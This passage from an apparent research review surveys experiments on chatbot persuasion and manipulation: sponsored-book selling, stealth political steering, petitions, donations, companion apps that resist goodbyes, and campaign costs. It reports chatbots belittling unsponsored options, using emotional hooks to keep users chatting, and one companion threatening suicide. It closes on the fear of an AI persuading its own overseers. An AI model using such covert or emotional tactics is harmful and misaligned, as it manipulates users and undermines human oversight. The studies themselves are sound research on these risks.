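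The chatbot became less persuasive and harder to detect for the same reason. Its effect above the 20% chance level roughly halved, from 41 percentage points to 21, and the share of people who noticed any bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%. Salvi and colleagues estimate that the tactics and language features they measured account for more than 90% of the difference in persuasion between the two groups. This is a statistical association, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation and may have used more of them with customers who were easier to persuade.

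An operator who cares only about sales would choose the open hard sell, which sold one and a half times as many sponsored books as the discreet chatbot. An operator who also fears complaints or an investigation might choose the discreet chatbot, which still sold sponsored books at almost twice the rate of the search page.

### Labels that people don't use

The share who chose sponsored books was 5.7 points lower with the "Sponsored" labels, a difference that could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true change between a fall of 12 points and a rise of 1. Even a 12-point fall would remove only about 30% of the effect above chance, compared with about half for the intent disclosure in politics. Salvi and colleagues ran the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, so the two groups of customers may have differed slightly.

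Detection accuracy was only 35.1%, even though the screen marked the promoted books as promoted. The team suggests that people noticed that certain books had sponsors but didn't use this to judge what the chatbot wrote about them. The chatbot sometimes even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Some people overlook labels entirely. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people completed everyday tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one that inserted advertisements without disclosing them, or one that labelled its sponsored suggestions. Participants did not know that the experiment was about advertising. Among those who used the chatbot with labels, 49% noticed no advertisement, according to *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), the paper behind the article. People rated responses with undisclosed advertisements as more credible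 and helpful than the ordinary chatbot's, whereas labels made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive. Each group had only about 60 people, and the ratings measure how people felt about the chatbot, not what they bought.

A company therefore has a commercial reason to make its labels hard to notice. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026), a study of software that spots advertisements in AI-written answers, cites marketing research showing that adverts designed to look like ordinary content work better when readers are unaware of them. Some publishers respond by putting their labels in fine print and pale lettering. If that finding carries over to chatbots, a label that people notice and understand should make an advert less effective, and the small effect in the bookshop would be partly due to the label's design.

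Customers may do better to change how the chatbot answers. *Just Ask for a Table* tested requests that an ordinary user could type, and found that asking for a table in about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. That makes sense if the bookshop chatbots are typical, since a table makes it harder to describe one option at length and the others in a few flat words. The test measured what the models recommended and did not involve shoppers.

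### Eight weeks of stealth

Nearly all of these participants were in conversations that researchers had arranged. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures how opinions change when people have no choice about exposure. Outside an experiment, a chatbot built to discuss tax policy needs users who are willing to talk about it. A chatbot could instead slant its answer when the subject comes up, without the user noticing.

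*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

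If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations. By this rough estimate, the true effect of stealth could be zero or as large as 0.12, which would still be only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

People who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may mention economic policy no more than once or twice in eight weeks. A small average effect could therefore mean that slanted answers are unpersuasive, or that users received very few of them. The second explanation would be less reassuring about an assistant that people consult about the news every day. Timing may also have favoured the open conversation, which came after the period of ordinary use. If the researchers measured opinions soon afterwards, its effect would have had little time to fade.

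Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is a strong reason not to expect a 10-point shift from every political chatbot. It applies less to companies that decide what a popular assistant brings up unprompted, since the stealth chatbot in this experiment had to wait for an opportunity to persuade.

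The result seems to conflict with the British experiment, in which a chatbot with a hidden purpose was twice as persuasive as one whose purpose people knew. But that chatbot was told only to hide its goal, and it argued at full strength from the first message. Kalla's stealth chatbot and the bookselling chatbot that hid its sales pitch had to argue discreetly. Hiding its purpose helps a persuader, but having to avoid notice makes it less persuasive, and the second effect seems to have been much larger over eight weeks of ordinary use.

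### Politics and shopping

The political and shopping experiments disclosed different things, so comparing them doesn't show that disclosure works in politics and fails in shops. The political participants learned that a chatbot had, or might have, instructions to change their opinion. The book buyers learned that certain products had sponsors and that the chatbot would promote some of them, but not that it would belittle the alternatives, which seems to have been its most effective tactic. Labelling a product as sponsored may draw buyers' attention away from what the chatbot says about the other products.

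The choices also mattered to people to different degrees. Someone with a view on immigration has a reason to resist when they learn that a chatbot wants to change it. Few people have a view on which of 5,495 e-books they ought to read, so if the chatbot suggests one that sounds good, they may not mind that it is sponsored. There is some support for this in the bookshop experiment, where between 61% and 70% of each group took a dollar when the team offered it instead of the book they had picked. Most people apparently cared little about their choice, so a label disclosing the sponsorship gave them little reason to resist.

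Salvi and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. People who had used the persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as people who had used the search page, which the team takes as a sign that the chatbot created genuine interest. After learning about the sponsorship in full, another 5% or so of participants in the persuasion groups gave up their book, compared with 1% in the search group. Even people who had seen the labels reacted this way, which suggests that the labels had left out something they considered important.

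The bookshop result may also not generalise to larger purchases. The team tested one cheap product in a single session, and customers buying a pension or a laptop might read a "Sponsored" label with more care. However, the experiment measured only which book people chose, and an assistant might also persuade them to buy things they had not planned to buy. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) gives the example of someone planning a weekend nearby and a chatbot that mentions the unpredictable weather and suggests somewhere more exciting.

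Both explanations are conjectures, because no one has tested the same disclosure in both settings. Salvi and colleagues did not show their customers the chatbot's instructions, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test a political chatbot whose label named only the sponsor.

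## Emotional pressure, manipulation and getting people to act

The AI Act's ban concerns behaviour, but most of the political experiments measured opinions. Someone who already supports a cause may sign a petition when asked, without any change of opinion. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions after the same conversations. The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

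### Signing a petition

The team ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults in total. Each participant talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. In most conversations, the chatbot's task was to get the participant to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs, without revealing this aim. The control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling.

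Everyone could then sign the petition by going to a separate web page, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind it. The team counted only people who completed every step.

The chatbots raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation about 8p more from a bonus worth between 50p and £4. They clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that earned money for the organisation, but that result depended on the child poverty petition.

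Part of the effect may come from spending seven minutes on a cause just before a request to support it. The control group talked about something else, and no group read a leaflet or talked to a human campaigner. The team reviewed other petition experiments and found the chatbots' effects similar to, and in many cases larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, although results varied considerably between studies.

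### Agreement and action

In the first experiment, the combinations of model and instructions that did more to increase support for a petition did not collect more signatures (a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations). Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18, which could also be due to chance.

These correlations come from few data points, so by a rough calculation the true figure could be above 0.5 in the first experiment and nearly 0.8 in the second. The evidence about information is firmer, because the team assigned the instructions at random and registered this analysis before the second experiment. In the first experiment, telling a chatbot to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. How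 much people felt they had learned predicted changes in opinion well in both experiments but did not predict signing.

The chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Supporters need little further evidence, but they may need a push to act now. Political scientists call this mobilisation, as opposed to persuasion.

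The second experiment compared eight strategies, and the team reports these effects on signing for four of them:

| Strategy | What the chatbot tries to do | Extra signatures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among all the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person make a concrete plan: when, where and how they will act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge, so that signing seems the consistent thing to do | 20.6 |
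| Information about the issue | Give new facts, evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

The other four strategies used vivid appeals to empathy and outrage, told people they were the sort who act on their values, had them imagine regretting it if they didn't act, or gave evidence of what one person's action can achieve. All eight produced more signatures than the control conversation.

Information about the issue was the least effective strategy, but it still had about two thirds of the effect of the combined strategy. The choice of strategy mattered much more for opinions, where the weakest raised support by 0.02 standard deviations and the strongest by 0.25. The team concludes that the hardest part of getting people to act may be getting them to talk to the chatbot at all.

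Some of the successful strategies are more manipulative than others. Helping a supporter decide when to sign gives them no new reason to sign, but it helps them do something they already want to do. Commitment escalation relies on people's wish to appear consistent, which has nothing to do with whether the petition is any good. Under Klenk's account, commitment escalation would probably be manipulation if the operator chose it only because it works.

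### Asking for money

In the last of their experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 fundraisers from the British firm AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text with the AI or a fundraiser, while a control group discussed a non-political topic with a chatbot. All of them then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to the charity.

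The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the fundraisers. With the AI, the share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher, and those who gave also gave about 13 pence more. The experiment used only text, and the team cautions that people may be more persuasive by voice or in person.

The AI's instructions were to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, so facts can help prompt action if they concern the action itself, not just the cause. But the experiment did not test any other instructions, so it can't show how much the facts contributed. Participants rated the AI above the fundraisers on all seven persuasive mechanisms the team asked about. The biggest gap was in helping them plan how to act, which was not the strategy the AI had been told to follow. The team notes that people who felt convinced may have given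 high ratings on everything.

About four and a half months later, the team gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable remaining effect. This is less reassuring than the fading of political opinions, because a charity or a fraudster keeps the money even if the donor's change of mind doesn't last.

### Telling a model to manipulate

The chatbots in the petition and donation experiments had instructions to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also told a model to manipulate, which they define as deliberately bypassing or weakening people's ability to reason. They measured how often the model tried to manipulate (propensity) separately from how often people changed their beliefs or acted (efficacy).

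Nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India used Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, the model was told to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative cues. In another, it had the same goal but was told not to invent information or deceive anyone. The control group read cards that favoured one side.

Participants discussed one of three subjects and then had a chance to act:

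- **Public policy.** They could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
- **Finance.** They divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then stake a bonus on their choice.
- **Health.** They chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented, but participants didn't learn this until afterwards.

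To measure propensity, the team had another language model check the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and "othering and maligning" (disparaging people as outsiders). At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only the hidden goal. So developers can't assume that a model will argue fairly just because nobody told it to manipulate.

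Adding manipulative instructions did little to make the model more effective. On public policy, the manipulative version and the version with only a hidden goal both changed more opinions and collected more signatures than the cards did, with no clear difference between the two. In finance, both versions did better than the cards at changing people's preferences and getting them to stake their bonus. The manipulative instructions gave an added advantage there only in strengthening preferences people already had. In health, the manipulative version persuaded more people to switch supplements than either the cards or the hidden-goal version did. The hidden-goal version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing health preferences.

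The AI was least effective overall on health. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, cites this result as a reason to test each high-stakes area separately. Part of the difference may come from the experiment's design. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and worked unusually well, so the AI had a stronger baseline to beat. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safeguards made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

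Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, while conversations that disparaged others or made people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. None of the cues was significantly associated with what people did. These are correlations, so they don't show that guilt backfires, since a model may use guilt only when a user is already resisting.

Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act on policy and health, although their existing opinions strengthened less often, which is another case where opinions and actions did not change together. The team combined the experimental conditions for these comparisons, so the differences may partly reflect how willing people in each country are to sign or spend in an online study, rather than how easily an AI can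 manipulate them.

### Advice with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether a chatbot needs psychological tactics to steer people towards bad decisions. They had 233 people talk to a chatbot about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication, or personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Harmful purchases included a product that might not exist and a cheap product with high subscription fees. Harmful ways of coping included withdrawing from the problem and blaming oneself.

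One version of GPT-4o was meant to help participants. Another had a hidden goal of steering them towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten exchanges.

On personal problems, 12.8% of choices shifted to a harmful option after people talked to the helpful chatbot, compared with 42.3% for the chatbot with the hidden goal and 41.5% for the one with the goal and the tactics. On purchases, both manipulative versions produced harmful shifts in about 60% of cases. The paper gives two figures for the helpful chatbot on purchases, 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results, both far below 60%.

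Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm. Their design doesn't fully support this, because even the version without a list of tactics had instructions to consider the vulnerabilities in each participant's personality before choosing how to reply. The experiment shows only that a list of named tactics added little to instructions that already targeted people's weaknesses. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the list could have helped or hurt by about 10 points without the experiment detecting it.

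The choices were hypothetical and the products had no brand names, so participants' only information came from the descriptions and the chatbot. Someone buying a real fitness tracker could read reviews or ask a friend. On the other hand, the team excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who might have been easier to manipulate.

Most participants rated the manipulative chatbots as helpful. On purchases, 28.9% of those who talked to the version with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the version without it. As in the bookshop experiment, the more elaborate sales technique was easier to notice. On personal problems, fewer than 10% mentioned such signs with either version.

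### Companion chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Many earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. Users said goodbye, rather than just closing the app, in 12% to 23% of the conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones.

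The team tested six apps with 200 goodbyes each, using GPT-4o to play the user. Across five apps, 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app doesn't have to behave this way. The test can't show whether the other companies designed the behaviour or their chatbots picked it up in training.

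The team then had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

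| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to tell (fear of missing out) | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
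| Claims to exist only for the user and to need them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer. The team's analysis points to curiosity when the chatbot hinted at something more, and to anger, which made people send more messages without staying much longer. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain the effect. Many people were also being polite. Among 250 people who answered a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% did so courteously or softened their exit in some way, as when one person told the chatbot to take care of itself.

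The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it seems to work without much of a relationship. It also kept people longer than any other tactic, yet made them no more likely to want to quit the app or warn others about it, so a company risks little by using it. Readers recognised the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but apparently didn't mind enough to object.

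An extra 80 seconds in a chat is a small effect, and these participants had just met the chatbot. Pleas from a companion of several months might affect people differently. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 25 who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed participants into continuing conversations, claimed to need their care and sometimes made unwanted sexual advances. One responded to talk of a break-up by threatening suicide. Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship.

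Interviews with 16 people, recruited partly through their public posts about their relationships, can't show how common this is or how much it changes what users do. But *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), which examined five popular companion apps, also reports substantial use of manipulative design, along with features borrowed from games.

There is less evidence that companion chatbots are addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. The trial assigned people to a companion, whereas Chen and Hiniker's participants had sought one out and fallen in love with it.

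### How much of this is ordinary argument?

On policy opinions, these experiments fit the earlier finding that language models persuade mainly with information, and appeals to fear and guilt were not associated with larger shifts. Ordinary argument explains much less of what people did. Information about the issue was the least effective way to collect signatures, and the most effective reply to a goodbye promised information without giving any.

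The manipulation that worked rarely looked like pressure. When Sabour and colleagues gave a chatbot a list of tactics, it most often tried to make the user feel good, doing so in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about personal problems. Guilt trips and fabricated information each appeared in 5% of replies or fewer. A chatbot that praises a user's taste and lists the real advantages of an overpriced product is giving reasons, and each may be true. As with the bookselling chatbots, a transcript could pass for ordinary advice unless the reader knew what the operator wanted and what the chatbot had left out.

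Software that looks for manipulative language may therefore fail to show how much a conversation changes people's beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or investing. Some of the chatbots had hidden goals, which were harmful in some conversations and beneficial in others. The team tested four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on the conversations, and the results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models asked to predict the size of the shift directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, though some consistently overestimated or underestimated it.

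For ethical reasons, none of the controlled experiments with manipulative chatbots put anyone at risk of serious harm. The stakes were small bonuses, invented products or a few more minutes of chat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites such ethical concerns as a reason why manipulation is hard to study in realistic settings, and says that understanding of how it works is limited. The largest gap in the evidence is on long relationships. Guilt had no measurable influence on people who had known a chatbot for 15 minutes, which De Freitas and colleagues had expected because guilt usually depends on closeness. They did not test it on people who had confided in the same companion nightly for a year.

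## Reach, cost and repetition

Nearly every experiment on AI persuasion measures how a conversation changes the people who have it. A campaign or company that wants to change the opinion of a whole population also has to reach people and get them to talk. The total is a product of four numbers:

total change = people reached × share who engage × effect × share that lasts

The people reached are everyone who gets the message or the invitation to chat. The share who engage is the fraction of them who take part, for example by replying to a text. The effect is the number of percentage points the conversation adds to support for a position among those who take part. The share that lasts is the fraction of the effect that remains on the day it matters, such as election day.

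Suppose a campaign texts a million people, 1% of them reply, the conversation raises support among those who reply by 20 points, and a third of that gain lasts until the vote. The campaign has gained about 670 supporters. Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the reply rate would double the gain. In practice, the number of people reached and the share who reply vary more than persuasiveness does. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on political advertising, misinformation and AI propaganda, argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

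### Who answers

Participants in experiments engage because researchers pay them to. In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns tried AI conversations on voters who were not being paid. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material, hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One candidate who used them was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI". A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026).

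The response rates come from four sources. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, gave Javaid its figures. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) cites the rate that one midterm campaign reported. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) covers a group that texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters on behalf of a liberal judge. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot.

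| Outreach | Replied at all | Had a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Political's texts | 5–10% | 0.5–2% (ten or more texts) |
| One midterm campaign's texts | 1.7% | 0.2–0.3% (an hour or more) |
| Wisconsin court election texts | 0.9% | Not reported |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 1.2% | 0.9% (two or more messages) |

The highest figures come from a company with a product to sell, and some replies may have been requests to stop. Even so, the four sources roughly agree that about one person in a hundred, or fewer, has anything like the conversations tested in the experiments. Phone calls have done no better. A Democratic congressional candidate used an openly artificial voice called Ashley in 2024, and most people who answered hung up within seconds, according to The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024).

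### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues turned engagement rates into prices. They first ran two experiments with 10,417 people, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, and found the chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the first experiment, both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The team then divided the cost of reaching one person by the lasting effect on that person:

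| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chat, recruited by Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chat, recruited by Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat with a member of a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper than video advertisements because the team assumed that video keeps only 1% of its experimental effect when people watch at home, where they pay less attention. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign practitioners the team asked, and the median was 14%. At 14%, persuading a voter by video would cost about $7, roughly a tenth of what a chatbot would cost for a voter recruited through unpaid Meta advertisements. The chatbots are cheaper only if video keeps less than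 about 2% of its experimental effect.

The team also assumed that the chatbots would keep their full experimental effect in practice, although people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than paid survey participants. Both choices favour the chatbots, which makes them cautious choices for the team's conclusion that chatbots did not yet threaten democracies much more than ordinary campaigning. But they also make the comparison of $48 to $74 with $100 a poor basis for saying that AI persuasion is cheaper.

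Almost all of the $3.68 went on finding someone willing to talk. Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, so cheaper models would hardly change the cost per persuaded voter, but more persuasive models would. In the later benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le, newer models raised support for the same tuition policy by 20 points. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to roughly $30 to $50.

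Chen and colleagues also estimated how far each method could expand. A month of YouTube advertising might reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The number of votes won per person reached is similar, at 0.05% for YouTube and 0.04% for Meta. The assumed effect of a conversation is a hundred times that of a video, but only about one in a hundred people shown the Meta advertisement would have a conversation.

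### Fading and repetition

Part of the opinion change from a political conversation fades. In the *Science* experiments, around 40% of the effect lasted a month. How much seems to last also depends on how opinion is measured. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks when measured by the average of three graded questions, but only about 38% when measured by the yes-or-no version of one of them. A campaign with a fixed budget would therefore do better to hold its conversations shortly before the vote.

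Fading matters less when persuasion is repeated. If an assistant slanted its answers a little every week, each week would add a small effect while the earlier ones faded. If each effect faded to 40% of its original size after a month and kept fading at that rate, the total would level off, reaching about four fifths of its maximum after eight weeks. On that assumption, the small effect that Kalla found after eight weeks of stealth persuasion is close to the most the method could achieve at that intensity.

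The assumption that effects fade at a constant rate probably fails over longer periods. It would leave about 1% of an effect after five months, far less than the 14% that remained after five to ten months in the contest with expert persuaders. Some of the change seems to last, and what lasts could accumulate for years, but this is very hard to test. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short partisan article or video clip could last up to a week, but concluded that detecting the build-up from several would take an unrealistic number of participants.

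### The missing effects

Tadepalli argues that if AI systems were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, the effects would be visible by now, and they aren't. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost heavily. If AI had been changing minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained traction with real audiences, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

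Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments are persuasion on "easy mode", because participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their views strongly, and trust the chatbot by default. Simon reached a similar view in September 2026, arguing that persuasion has become very cheap in theory but attention is scarce. Simon expects this and other bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future.

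The advertising evidence is weaker than it looks because AI-generated videos don't test the conversations that produced large effects in experiments. Conversations probably took up little of the $187 million, judging by the few campaigns that used chatbots. Polls are also limited evidence, since they already reflect any persuasion that happened before they were taken, and a four-point miss in key races has many possible causes. Chen and colleagues' most ambitious scenario, with 130 million people reached, yields 57,000 votes, which no poll could detect. Polls would barely detect the effects of ordinary campaigning either. Text messages raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News.

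A small change in a population can also conceal a strong effect on a few people. Political economists separate the two with the persuasion rate, which is the share of those exposed who act because of the message, among those who would not have acted anyway:

f = (yₜ − y_c) / (r × (eₜ − e_c)) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

Here yₜ − y_c is the difference in behaviour between the groups with and without the message, eₜ − e_c is the difference in their exposure, r is the fraction of the nominally exposed whom the message actually reached, and y₀ is the share who would have acted without the message. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of rhetoric that blames opponents, applied the formula to donations. The persuasion rate was 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everyone who could have been exposed, and about 9.45% if it reached a tenth of them. The missing effects that Tadepalli describes are thus what one would expect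 if chatbots persuade strongly but seldom reach people.

Another reply is that experiments may understate what an unscrupulous persuader could do. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points to the covert experiment on Reddit, where GPT-4o reportedly ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. When OpenAI had contractors grade GPT-4o's arguments in a similar format, it ranked around the 78th percentile. The gap is only suggestive, because the Reddit figure is based on minds changed and OpenAI's on graders' opinions. Reddit users had also come to the forum to argue, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. Linch still gives the weak real-world record more weight than the experiments, and places current AI between an average person and an average professional persuader.

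Getting voters' attention is not a problem when they start the conversation themselves. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of voters in a May 2026 Change Research survey planned to get political information from chatbots. The pollsters recruited respondents through digital advertisements and text messages, so the true share may be lower. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who asked Claude how to keep Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate. Nothing suggests that anyone had told Claude to favour Bass, but a company that wanted its chatbot to favour a candidate could reach such voters without texting them.

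### Hidden steering against open persuasion

Arguing openly would work better for that company than steering quietly only if enough users agreed to have the conversation. Suppose, using the effects from Kalla's experiment, that hidden steering moves every user by 1 percentage point and one open conversation moves each participant by 21. Among a million users, hidden steering would gain 10,000 supporters. Open persuasion would gain more only if over 1/21 of users, or about 4.8%, took part. At the 1% engagement typical of campaign texts, it would gain 2,100.

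Kalla also reported the effects in standard deviations, 0.034 and 0.36, which give a break-even point of about 9.4%. This differs from the 4.8% partly because the 1-point figure is rounded. Anything from 0.5 to 1.5 points would round to 1, so rounding alone allows a break-even point between 2.4% and 7.1%. The break-even point also rises if the open conversation's effect fades. If only a third of that effect survives until election day while the hidden steering continues, the 4.8% becomes 14%.

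All of this assumes that hidden steering works, but the estimate of 0.034 is small enough that the true effect may be zero. In that case, open persuasion would have the larger total at any level of engagement, however many users hidden steering reached. The experiment could also be consistent with an effect of roughly 0.12, which would put the break-even point at one user in three. The evidence therefore doesn't show which method has the larger total, though it does show that a company with a very large audience could gain more from an effect too small for Kalla's experiment to detect than a campaign could gain from a highly persuasive chatbot that few people answer.

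### Small effects and a test of harm

A ban that requires significant harm and a decision the person would not otherwise have made is hard to apply to an influence of this kind. If a chatbot talks one person into handing over their savings, a court can identify the victim, the changed decision and the size of the loss, even though the population as a whole is unaffected. A one-point shift moves a net one user in a hundred to the other side, and nobody can tell which user that was. If the subject is a vote, that person has lost no money and suffered no injury.

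Any harm is apparent only across many users. If hidden steering moved one voter in a hundred from one candidate to the other, the margin between them would change by two points, enough to reverse a close election. The AI Act mentions groups of people, and the Commission tells authorities to consider how many people a harm affects and whether it accumulates. This helps establish the size of the harm. It helps less with the requirement that a technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission says minor influences don't qualify, and the influence on each user is minor.

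Proof would also be difficult, because no single conversation would reveal a one-point effect. An authority would need to compare users who got slanted answers with similar users who did not. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations takes about 13,600 people in each of two groups, or fewer if researchers know everyone's earlier opinions. The Kalla study had 3,160 people in three groups. A company that runs a popular assistant could quickly run such a test on its own users, but an outside authority would need the company's data.

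## What frontier AI safety researchers fear from persuasion

Researchers who study the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, fear three things from persuasion: an AI system that talks its own overseers into a bad decision, a company or government that gains too much influence by controlling the best model, and campaigns or fraudsters with an unlimited supply of skilled advocates. A campaign that texts a million voters first has to get them to reply, but an AI system's overseers read its messages as part of their job, and one of them may have the power to approve something dangerous.

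### Altman's forecast

Tadepalli quotes an October 2023 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence." Altman said this might lead to some very strange outcomes. In October 2026 Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, predicted that super-persuasive superintelligences would overwhelm a great many people, possibly including himself.

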